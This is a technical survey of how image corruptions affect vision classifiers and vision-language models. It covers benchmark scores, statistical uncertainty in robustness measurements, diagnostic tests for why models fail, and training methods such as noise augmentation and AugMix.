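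Scores from different tests often look alike but aren't comparable. Before comparing two scores, a team should check that both tests used the same corruptions, strengths and image size, that neither model trained on the test corruptions, and that both scores were divided by the same model's errors on the same task. For example, the mCE of 62.9 that Saxena and colleagues report for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B can't be compared with ResNeXt-101's 62.2, because they divided by the errors of another vision-language model, Gemma-3-12B, on multiple-choice questions.

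Robustness can also be measured without counting errors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far corruption moves a network's embedding, the list of numbers it produces for an image. They altered each image in several ways and found the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. Its radius is 0 if the embeddings don't change and 1 if they are spread evenly in every direction. In tests of DINOv2 and CLIP, an older network trained on captioned images, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as this kind of measure rose. A team with mostly unlabelled images could fit the line once on a labelled sample and use it to estimate accuracy on the rest. But no formula converts the radius into an mCE. Liu and colleagues also report that glass blur lowered one ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4%. That figure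 covers one corruption at strengths they chose, so it can't be compared with DINOv2's 24.1 on ImageNet-C.

### Vision-language models in 133 settings

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open vision-language models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench questions are mostly about what a picture shows. MMMU-Pro has specialist questions in subjects from economics to pharmacy, with ten possible answers each. They applied 42 corruptions at three strengths each, plus seven changes that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings. The main results come from the nine models that answered with a single letter. The other two wrote out their reasoning first.

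The table gives the MMBench results for five of the nine. The last two columns use measures explained below.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst drop, in points | Severe failures | Visual gain, in points | Mean relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 | 5 of 133 | 47.7 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 30.2 | 7 of 133 | 48.2 | 5.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 | 6 of 133 | 48.4 | 4.4% |
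| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.5 | 13 of 133 | 44.9 | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 32.1 | 11 of 133 | 44.1 | 6.4% |

Most settings lowered scores only slightly, but a few lowered them a lot. The strongest "upsample" setting, which enlarges the picture by a factor of six, was the worst for all nine models. Molmo2-8B lost 33.9 points on it, the largest drop in the test. Enlarging a picture shouldn't remove anything from it, so a team that sees this result should check the pixels that reached the network before blaming the model.

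Mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered them by only 1.6. The 1.6 figure may be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, the same darkening lowers the three Qwen models' scores by 4.0 points on average, but another table shows that it turned only 3.1% of their answers from right to wrong, and the drop can't be larger than that. Mild glass blur lowered those three models' scores by 7.0 points, so it did more harm whichever figure is correct.

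Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad an image looks is a weak guide to how hard it is for a model. The comparison supports this, but "mild" and "strong", like the severity levels in ImageNet-C, are not comparable across corruptions. Glass blur even did less harm to the Qwen models as its setting rose, with the drop in score shrinking from 7.0 points to 4.1. Only the amount of smoothing increases in the listed settings, so the stronger versions may have smoothed over the pixels that glass blur shuffles.

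Some changes to the images also changed the correct answer. Flipping a picture from left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points on average, but it also changes which of two people stands on the left, so a model asked that question should change its answer. Inverting the colours, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, likewise changes the correct answers to questions about colour. These losses therefore overstate the models' weakness by an unknown amount.

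### Visual gain and relative corruption error

A vision-language model can answer some questions from the text alone. If it ignores the picture, damage to the picture can't hurt it, and it will look robust. To detect this, Saxena and colleagues also asked every question with the image removed. Visual gain is the difference:

$$\text{VG} = \text{accuracy with the clean image} - \text{accuracy without an image}$$

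Relative corruption error is the share of this gain that a corruption takes away:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the clean image} - \text{accuracy with the corrupted image}}{\text{VG}}$$

Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 40.2% without images, so its visual gain is 48.2 points. The worst corruption lowered its score by 26.3 points, or about 55% of that gain. If the loss were 100%, the model would do as well with no images.

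Like relative mCE, this measures how much performance a model loses under corruption, not how well it performs overall. On average, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 5.2% of its visual gain (about 2.5 points) and Molmo2-8B lost 4.4% (about 2.1 points). But Qwen3-VL-8B started higher and still answered more questions correctly under corruption.

The measure becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. The gain averaged only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1 points from the images, and its average relative corruption error was −6.8%. Multiplying the two gives −0.5 points, so the model scored about half a point higher with corrupted images than with clean ones.

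The half-point gain isn't evidence that corruption improved the model's sight, because it amounts to two or three questions out of 532, and all 133 settings are compared with the same clean run. Missing three questions by chance in that run would make the whole average negative. The result does show that the model got little from the pictures when it had to answer at once. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, corruption lowered its score by 1.3 points on average. A low or negative error on MMMU-Pro is therefore poor evidence of robustness, and it can change with the prompt.

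Two settings each lowered this model's score by 7.4 points, more than its entire visual gain of 7.1 points. Saxena and colleagues call these settings "truly adversarial", though the 0.3-point difference amounts to one or two questions and no attacker was involved.

### How much of a difference is chance

Any test uses a sample of the questions it could have asked. If a model gets a share $a$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of that share is

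$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

and the true value usually lies within two standard errors. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each question set to save computing time. With 869 MMBench questions and 88.4% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the margin is about 2 points either way. With 532 MMMU-Pro questions and 35% accuracy, it is 2.1 points, for a margin of about 4.

The margin of error on MMMU-Pro may be even wider. No whole number of correct answers out of 532 gives scores such as 31.5%, 40.7% and 42.0%, but these scores are possible with 324 questions. If only 324 questions counted, the margin is about 5 points.

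The margin for a *loss* of accuracy is smaller than these figures suggest, because the model answers the same questions with clean and corrupted images. Only the answers that change matter. If a share $h$ goes from right to wrong and a share $g$ goes from wrong to right, the loss is $h-g$ and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{h+g-(h-g)^2}{n}}$$

Mild glass blur changed 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's MMBench answers from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right. The net loss of 8.2 points has a standard error of 1.2, so it is clearly real. A typical mild corruption changed 1.8% of answers to wrong and 1.1% to right, and that net loss of 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.6, could easily be chance. A team needs about 2,000 questions to measure a loss to within 1 point when 5% of the answers change. Testing more models on the same questions doesn't help, because an unrepresentative set of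 questions affects all of them.

Picking the worst of many settings also exaggerates small effects. If 133 corruptions had no effect and each measured loss had an independent standard error of 1 point, the largest measured loss would still be about 2.6 points. This matters little for a drop of 33.9 points, but more for Molmo2-8B's worst drop on MMMU-Pro, which was 5.6 points. A team should rerun its worst few settings on new questions before acting on a result of that size.

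The same problem affects a broader claim by Saxena and colleagues. For 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, and 56% on MMMU-Pro, some stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one. They attribute this to how the models behave, not to sampling error, because repeated runs give identical results. But those runs use the same questions, so they can't show whether the pattern would hold on other questions. If a corruption had no effect and its three results fell in random order, five of the six possible orders would have a stronger setting appearing to do less harm than a weaker one. Many of the MMMU-Pro cases probably arose this way, since most losses there are small.

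ImageNet-C has much less of this problem. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.2 points. The 75 versions all use the same photographs, though, so they are not 75 independent tests.

### Commercial models and a score of zero

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested three commercial and four open models on chemistry and mathematics questions with images. It applied blur, low contrast, rotation and centre cropping, each at four strengths. A separate test cut away more and more of the image from one side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two chemistry sets, the fairly easy ScienceQA and the hard MMJEE.

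| Model | ScienceQA: clean / corrupted / cut from one side | MMJEE: clean / corrupted / cut from one side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 / 80.3 / 70.0 | 21.7 / 20.8 / 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 / 43.6 / 68.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 / 53.5 / 18.4 | 6.5 / 6.4 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 87.2 / 84.2 / 71.3 | 13.0 / 17.8 / 14.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the MMJEE questions right with clean images, but 13.6% right with part of the image missing. The scores are consistent with a set of 46 questions. If only half of those had a single correct letter out of four, blind guessing would still get about six of them right, with roughly a 1 in 750 chance of getting none. The zero therefore suggests a cause other than poor chemistry knowledge.

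If the result is an error, the most likely source is answer extraction, the step in which a program finds the chosen letter in the model's reply. A model that explains its reasoning at length may reach the output limit before it names a letter, or name it in a form the program doesn't recognise. With half the picture missing, it might give a shorter reply that the program can read. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error, partly because they got the same result when they repeated the test with the same prompt and extraction program, but a faulty program would make the same mistake every time. They also cite the model's better results on ScienceQA, but there too it scored 10 points higher with part of the picture cut away than with the whole picture.

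Claude lost 15 points on corrupted ScienceQA images, but that loss can't count as a measurement of its robustness until someone reads the replies. The index that Rehman and Shafique propose doesn't help, because one of its terms divides by clean accuracy and is undefined when that accuracy is zero. Their table still lists an index of 0.298 for Claude on MMJEE, where its clean accuracy was zero.

Other rows also need checking. Most of the ScienceQA scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 94, but Gemini's 58.0% doesn't, so Gemini may have answered a different set of questions. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, scored 39.36% on clean ScienceQA images and averaged exactly 39.36% on corrupted ones. This could happen if the model ignored the images, or if the test program sent it the clean images every time. Asking the questions without images would help distinguish these explanations.

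GPT-4.1's results look more plausible. It lost about 5 points on ScienceQA, but the standard error of its clean score is 3.7 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. All three commercial models have successors, and these scores don't measure how robust those are.

A team that tests a current model through its maker's interface can avoid most of these problems with little effort by reading 50 replies from the clean run and 50 from the corrupted run alongside the letters that the program extracted. The team should put replies without a readable letter in a separate column, because a reply that the picture can't be made out is different from a confident wrong answer.

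## Finding out why a model fails on corrupted images

Scores show which corruptions a model handles badly but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. They are hard to tell apart because almost everything inside a network changes as an image gets worse, so any one change tends to correlate with accuracy. Undoing or isolating a single change and checking whether accuracy recovers gives better evidence.

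### Frequencies that blur removes and noise adds

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, or waves. Broad stripes (low frequencies) make up gradual changes in brightness, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up fine detail. Blur weakens the high frequencies. Averaging each pixel in a row with its two neighbours keeps about 99% of the strength of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, but only a third of one that repeats every two. Gaussian noise adds the same amount at every frequency. Photographs contain little at high frequencies, so noise swamps the fine detail first. Fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

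Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, introduced a map of the frequencies that disturb a particular network. It takes five steps:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$, where $i$ and $j$ set how quickly the stripes repeat down and across the image.
2. Make the matching striped pattern $U_{i,j}$ and scale it so that the squares of its values add up to 1.
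3. Add it to each test image $X$ at a fixed strength $v$, with a random sign $r$ of +1 or −1, treating each colour channel separately: $\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$.
4. Measure the network's error rate on these images and colour the cell $(i,j)$ accordingly.
5. Repeat for the other frequencies, with the lowest in the centre of the map.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used $v = 4$, which changes a pixel by about 32 of 255 brightness levels. The map has 1,024 cells, but most come in matching pairs, so about 500 patterns are enough. Testing each pattern on 1,000 images takes about half a million predictions.

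A network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made it much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat worse at the lowest. The accuracies below, averaged over five severities, show the same trade-off. The last column is for a network whose input was filtered to remove high frequencies during both training and testing.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Low-frequency input only |
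|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

The filter result is good evidence for the frequency explanation of blur, because a network that never had access to fine detail lost less than two points when defocus removed that detail.

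The explanation works less well for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random waves with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became steadier at low frequencies on the map, but its accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of a photograph's content. The fog corruption also reduces contrast, which added waves don't imitate. Improvement on the map therefore doesn't guarantee better results on a corruption with the same frequencies.

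A more direct test subtracts each clean image from its corrupted copy, splits the difference into low and high frequencies, and adds each part to the clean image separately. If the high-frequency part alone causes most of the errors, the explanation holds for that model and corruption. This test also works for blur, where adding the high-frequency part of the difference removes fine detail. The map tests only added waves, but *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) cites work by Abello and colleagues that filters out individual frequencies instead.

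### Texture instead of shape

Noise may also cause errors because it ruins texture, the repeated surface pattern of fur or bark, while leaving outlines readable. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested how much networks depend on texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images in which texture and outline conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks then sorted the images into 16 categories.

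When people's answers matched either cue, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue.

ImageNet seems to encourage models to rely on texture. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right class in its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, the same design reached only 10.0%.

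Training a full ResNet-50 on the repainted images raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%. The resulting network also did better than the ordinary version on almost every distortion tested, including noise and contrast changes, without having trained on any of them. This is limited evidence that relying on shape made it more robust, because the repainted images differ from photographs in more than texture, and the added variety may have helped by itself. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both collections and then fine-tuning on the photographs raised it to 76.7%.

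The exception was blur, which the shape-trained network handled worse than the ordinary one did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings added a lot of high-frequency detail, which the network came to rely on. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites their work as showing that texture bias makes models sensitive to blur, but the blur result is evidence against that.

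The four networks are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Erol also describes Tu and colleagues' comparison of 84 CLIP models, which found that fine-tuning can reduce a useful preference for shape. A team should therefore measure this preference after fine-tuning.

A team can test whether a model relies on texture by making a few hundred conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, from pictures that the model classifies correctly. An easier check is to cut photographs into square patches and shuffle them, which keeps most of the texture but destroys the overall shape. If texture explains the failures, the classes that the model still recognizes best after shuffling should also lose the most accuracy under noise. This explanation is more plausible for animals than for road signs, which have plain surfaces.

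### Normalisation with outdated statistics

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation to keep their internal values in a standard range. For each channel, meaning the output of one filter, it computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $x$ is a value in that channel, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers learned in training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel over the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of both, which it normally uses for every image it processes after training.

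Suppose the stored mean is 10 and the stored variance is 16 (a standard deviation of 4), and take $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. In clear weather, values of 6 and 14 become −1 and 1. In fog, the same two places in the image give 15 and 17, and the channel has a mean of 16 and a variance of 1. Normalizing with the stored mean and variance turns 15 and 17 into 1.25 and 1.75. Both are too high, and the gap between them is a quarter of what it was in clear weather.

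The next step in many networks replaces negative values with zero. The clear image then gives 0 and 1, so the filter responds in only one place. The foggy image gives 1.25 and 1.75, so the filter responds in both. Later layers receive combinations of values that did not occur in training, and each layer may distort them further. Normalizing with the fog's own mean and variance would give −1 and 1 again.

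To test whether outdated normalisation statistics are causing the errors, engineers can record the mean and variance entering each normalisation layer for a few hundred clean and corrupted images, and then run the model once with the corrupted images' values in place of the stored ones. If most of the lost accuracy returns, outdated statistics were the main cause. The new values won't restore detail that blur has removed. The images need the usual mix of classes, because a batch of only stop signs would shift the statistics even without corruption.

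Many transformers use layer normalisation instead, which calculates the mean and variance from each input's own values. It has no stored statistics that could go out of date, and if a corruption only shifted and stretched all those values together, normalisation would cancel the effect. These models still fail on corrupted images, and a large CLIP model with layer normalisation got only 39.6% right on the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions, so something else must be causing the errors.

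### Embeddings that crowd together

CLIP classifies an image by turning it into an embedding of length 1, doing the same with a short description of each class, and choosing the description that matches best. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, examined how corruption changes the image embeddings. They computed two variances, one between classes and one within them:

$$V_{\text{inter}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2 \qquad V_{\text{intra}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|^2$$

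$C$ is the number of classes, $N_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $\bar z_c$ is the average embedding for class $c$, and $\bar z$ is the average embedding for all images. A good encoder should place the class averages far apart and keep the embeddings of each class close to their own average.

Bao and colleagues used the 15 standard corruptions at five severities, plus clean images, and tested a different CLIP model on each of three datasets. As corruption grew more severe, the variance of the embeddings generally shrank both within and between classes, an effect they call variance collapse. The table gives the correlation of each variance with accuracy.

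| Test images | Between classes | Within classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Their explanation is that the encoder also records the corruption. Take two classes with the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart. If fog adds 2 to the second number of every image, they become (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Scaling these back to length 1 gives about (0.45, 0.89) and (−0.45, 0.89), which are only 0.89 apart. The fog has used up most of the fixed length. For two equally common classes, Bao and colleagues derive

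$$V_{\text{inter}} \to \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\|\delta\|^2+s^2d_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the part of the embedding that separates the classes (not the mean from batch normalisation), $d_{\text{irr}}$ stands for irrelevant content such as background, $\delta$ is the part that the corruption adds to every image, $d_{\text{noise}}$ is its random part and $s$ is its severity. In the example, $\|\mu\|^2 = 1$, $s^2\|\delta\|^2 = 4$ and the rest is zero, so the between-class variance falls from 1 to 0.2.

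Crowding alone can't explain the wrong answers. Scaling an embedding to length 1 multiplies its match with every class description by the same number, so the best match doesn't change. Errors appear when the part that corruption adds to the embedding resembles one description more than another, or when random noise outweighs what is left of the class difference. The high correlations with accuracy don't settle whether crowding contributes to the errors, because any measure that declines steadily with severity will correlate with accuracy. The strongest support comes from an intervention on CIFAR-100-C, where adjusting the encoder to spread its predicted classes apart, together with some adjustment of the class descriptions, raised accuracy from 35.8% to 44.1%. *Uniformity First* (2025) also reports that it matters how evenly CLIP's embeddings spread out under corruption.

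A team can run two checks on its own encoder. First, it can count how often the model wrongly predicts each class. If fog pushes every embedding towards one description, a few classes will account for most of the errors. Second, it can train a linear probe on the embeddings of some labelled corrupted images and test it on others. If the probe recovers the lost accuracy, the embeddings still contain the class information, and the errors came from comparing them with the descriptions. If it doesn't, the encoder has probably lost the information or mixed it up too thoroughly for a single layer to separate.

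### Robustness during training

A network's robustness may also depend on when its first layers stop learning. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared ResNet-18's internal features for clean and corrupted copies of the same images throughout training. In the first layers, the two sets of features were most alike early on and then became less similar. Deeper layers showed no such decline. This finding about the first layers doesn't mean that the whole network was more accurate on corrupted images early in training.

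They then tried two ways of keeping the early state. One freezes the first layers early and trains only the rest. The other lets the first layers train for a while, then restores an early copy of them and continues training with very small changes. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data), accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with restoring.

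The gains varied a lot between networks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, freezing lowered the mean corruption error, averaged over four corrupted test sets, from 88.0 to 77.2 for WideResNet-50, but only from 94.2 to 92.6 for MobileNetV2. Accuracy on clean images usually fell. For a network trained on the full ImageNet with AutoAugment, a set of varied image alterations, restoring lowered the average corruption error from 74.9 to 73.0 but also lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 74.3%.

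Yang and colleagues froze the first layers at different times, from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and found gains throughout, with slightly smaller ones for later freezing. This casts doubt on the claim that early training creates robust features worth saving. At epoch 0 the first layers still have their random starting weights, so the gain there can't come from features learned in training. Freezing may instead help by limiting how closely the first layers fit clean images, which would still agree with the idea that later training does harm.

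The improvement also hardly carried over to real weather. DeepLabV3+, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, rose from 36.2 to 39.9 on synthetically corrupted scenes, but only from 42.4 to 42.5 on ACDC's real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow, and its score for rain fell.

A team that saves copies of its model during training can test each one on corrupted validation images. If accuracy on these images peaks well before accuracy on clean ones, an earlier copy may be the better choice. Linear probes at several depths show where in the network the problem starts. Yang and colleagues used them on networks trained with AugMix and Mixup, two methods that alter or blend training images. The gap between clean and corrupted images had narrowed in the deeper layers but hardly at all in the first ones.

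### Whether compressed models are more sensitive to blur

To run vision-language models on phones and in cars, developers either train smaller models or store the weights with fewer bits. Erol compared SmolVLM2-500M, which has about 500 million 16-bit weights, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 7 billion 4-bit weights. He expected blur to hurt the small model more, because its image encoder works at a fixed resolution, while Qwen's adapts to the image's size.

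The experiment didn't support this. On 100 images that both models had answered correctly, each model got three wrong when Gaussian blur was added. He then ran two more versions of Qwen on the same images.

| Model | Precision | Correct, clean | Correct, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16-bit | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16-bit | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16-bit | 81 | 77 |

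In the second and third rows, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen both got 97 blurred images right. They differ only on the clean images, where the 4-bit version scored 100 because Erol had picked images that it answered correctly. The selection did not depend on the 16-bit version's answers. The table therefore doesn't support Erol's interpretation that 4-bit storage makes Qwen more sensitive to blur.

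It doesn't rule out a difference either. With 100 images and six changed answers, the gap between the two main models is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The blur was also mild. Erol set its standard deviation to 2 pixels but cut the filter off at 5 × 5, which reduced the actual spread to about 1.3 pixels. A fairer test would use stronger blur, at least a thousand images chosen without looking at either model's answers, and the same model before and after compression.

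The small model had a much clearer weakness with uncorrupted images. When asked whether it was true that a visible object was *not* shown, it wrongly agreed in all 100 trials on COCO photographs, while Qwen did so in 14. A team that tested such a model only on blurred pictures could easily blame the blur for a failure to handle the word "not".

### An order of diagnosis

1. **Rule out a pipeline fault.** Compare the training and live pipelines on the fixed image set, because a mismatch there can imitate any of the problems above and is much cheaper to fix.

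2. **Profile the errors.** Break them down by corruption, severity and class, and count which wrong answers the model gives. Heavy losses on noise and pixelation with small ones on fog point towards high frequencies or texture. Losses on fog, contrast and brightness in a network with batch normalisation point towards outdated statistics. Wrong answers that pile up in a few classes suggest that the corruption is pushing the embeddings in one direction.

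3. **Run the matching test, cheapest first.** Replacing the normalisation statistics takes minutes, and splitting a corruption into low and high frequencies takes an afternoon. A linear probe needs labelled corrupted images, and conflict images take the most work to make. More than one test may come out positive, since noise adds high frequencies, ruins texture and shifts the statistics all at once. In that case, compare how much accuracy each correction restores, using the same images for all of them.

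## Training a model to withstand corruption

When the tests indicate that the problem is in the model rather than the pipeline, the obvious remedy is to train the model on the corruptions it will encounter. This usually works for those corruptions. The benefit for other corruptions varies a lot, but it is greater than early results suggested.

### Training on one type of blur or noise

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) trained VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, for three more passes on different mixtures of images. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

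| Test images | Original network | Sharp and defocused | Sharp and camera shake | Heavy defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Heavy defocus | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

In this experiment, training on one type of blur had mixed effects on accuracy with others, though later papers cite it as evidence that such training fails to transfer. Training on camera shake recovered most of the accuracy lost to defocus. Training on defocus improved accuracy on camera shake but slightly reduced it on horizontal motion blur. Defocus spreads light equally in all directions, while camera shake spreads it along an irregular path, so the shaken images probably exposed the network to more varied blur. The last column shows why sharp images should stay in the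 training mixture.

Results for noise looked less promising in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Networks trained on eight distortions did well on all eight, but they got only 11 to 14% right on a type of noise left out of training. Guessing would get 6% right, and a network trained on that noise gets over 70%.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much better result with milder noise. They took a trained ResNet-50, added Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch, and tuned the noise's strength. This beat almost every earlier method on ImageNet-C. They then trained a second network to produce the noise that most confused the classifier, and report that this also improved results on corruptions other than noise.

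The results depend on the strength of the noise and the share of clean images, so a failure at one setting doesn't rule out training with noise. But average accuracy across corruptions can improve while accuracy on some of them falls. Yin and colleagues, for example, found a large drop in accuracy on foggy images after training with noise.

### AugMix

Other researchers tried training on varied alterations that don't imitate any particular corruption. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a widely used version. For each training image, it works as follows:

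1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of brightness levels.
2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the image.
3. Average the three results with random weights.
4. Blend that average with the original image, again in a random proportion.
5. Repeat the process to get a second altered image, and train the network to give similar predictions for the original and both altered images.

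The first four steps amount to

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $m$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the chains turn a pixel value of 80 into 60, 120 and 180, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their weighted average is 102. With $m = 0.6$, the final value is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 102, or about 89. Blending keeps the result close to the original, because a long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable.

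The fifth step adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(p, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M]+\text{KL}[p_1\|M]+\text{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss for the original image and its label $y$. The network's class probabilities are $p$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the altered images, and $M$ is the average of the three. $\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M]$, the sum of $p\log(p/M)$ over the classes, measures how far $p$ is from $M$. The three KL values are averaged, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that average. If the network gives "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three images and assigns the remaining probability to "yield", the average is about 0.14. If the three predictions are identical, it is 0.

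On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured a lower mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error. Compared with that baseline, the improvement in mCE is about 8 points instead of 12.

Most of the benefit seems to come from variety in the training images. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-photograph version of the test, the error rate was 26.9% with ordinary training. Applying one random chain to each image reduced it to 17.0%, mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%.

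### Other ways to alter the training images

The table compares error rates for ResNet-50 with AugMix and with other methods, as measured by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. The error rates are plain percentages, not mCE. The last column is for ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten other corruptions explained below.

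| Method | Idea | Extra training cost | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Crops and mirror images | None | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | Add noise to a square of the image | Very little | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial noise training | Learn the most confusing noise | Training a second network | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix | Mix random chains, keep predictions consistent | Three predictions per image | 49.2% | 52.4% |
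| DeepAugment | Pass images through a network with disturbed internal values | Producing the altered images | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | Both | Both | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| PixMix | Blend in fractals and other intricate pictures | A collection of such pictures | – | – |
| PRIME | Random warps, colour changes and frequency filters | More image operations | – | – |

PixMix and PRIME appeared after this comparison. The comparison used adversarial noise and DeepAugment networks that their developers had already trained with different settings, so a gap of a point or two between rows means little.

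### When training images resemble the test

Developers exclude from training any image operation that also appears in ImageNet-C, so that the test corruptions are new to the model. For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues left out contrast and brightness changes and used no noise or blur.

Mintun and colleagues showed that this isn't enough, because different operations can produce similar images. For example, averaging an image with copies shifted one pixel left and one pixel right gives the same result as a three-pixel horizontal blur. AugMix shifts images and averages the results, so it can produce something close to motion blur without a blur operation. AugMix reduced the corruption error for motion blur from 84 to 66, one of its largest gains.

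To measure the resemblance, they used a trained network to turn each alteration $t$ into a list of numbers:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

$\hat f(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer for image $x$, so $f(t)$ is the average change that the alteration causes there. They then took a large sample $A$ of the alterations used in training and found the one closest to the average for a corruption $c$:

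$$d = \min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

They use the closest sample instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained one on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They computed this distance for 512 combinations of nine basic operations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, its rank correlation with the error rate was above 0.6, so models trained on images that resembled a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. For brightness and a few others, the distance was a poor predictor of the error rate.

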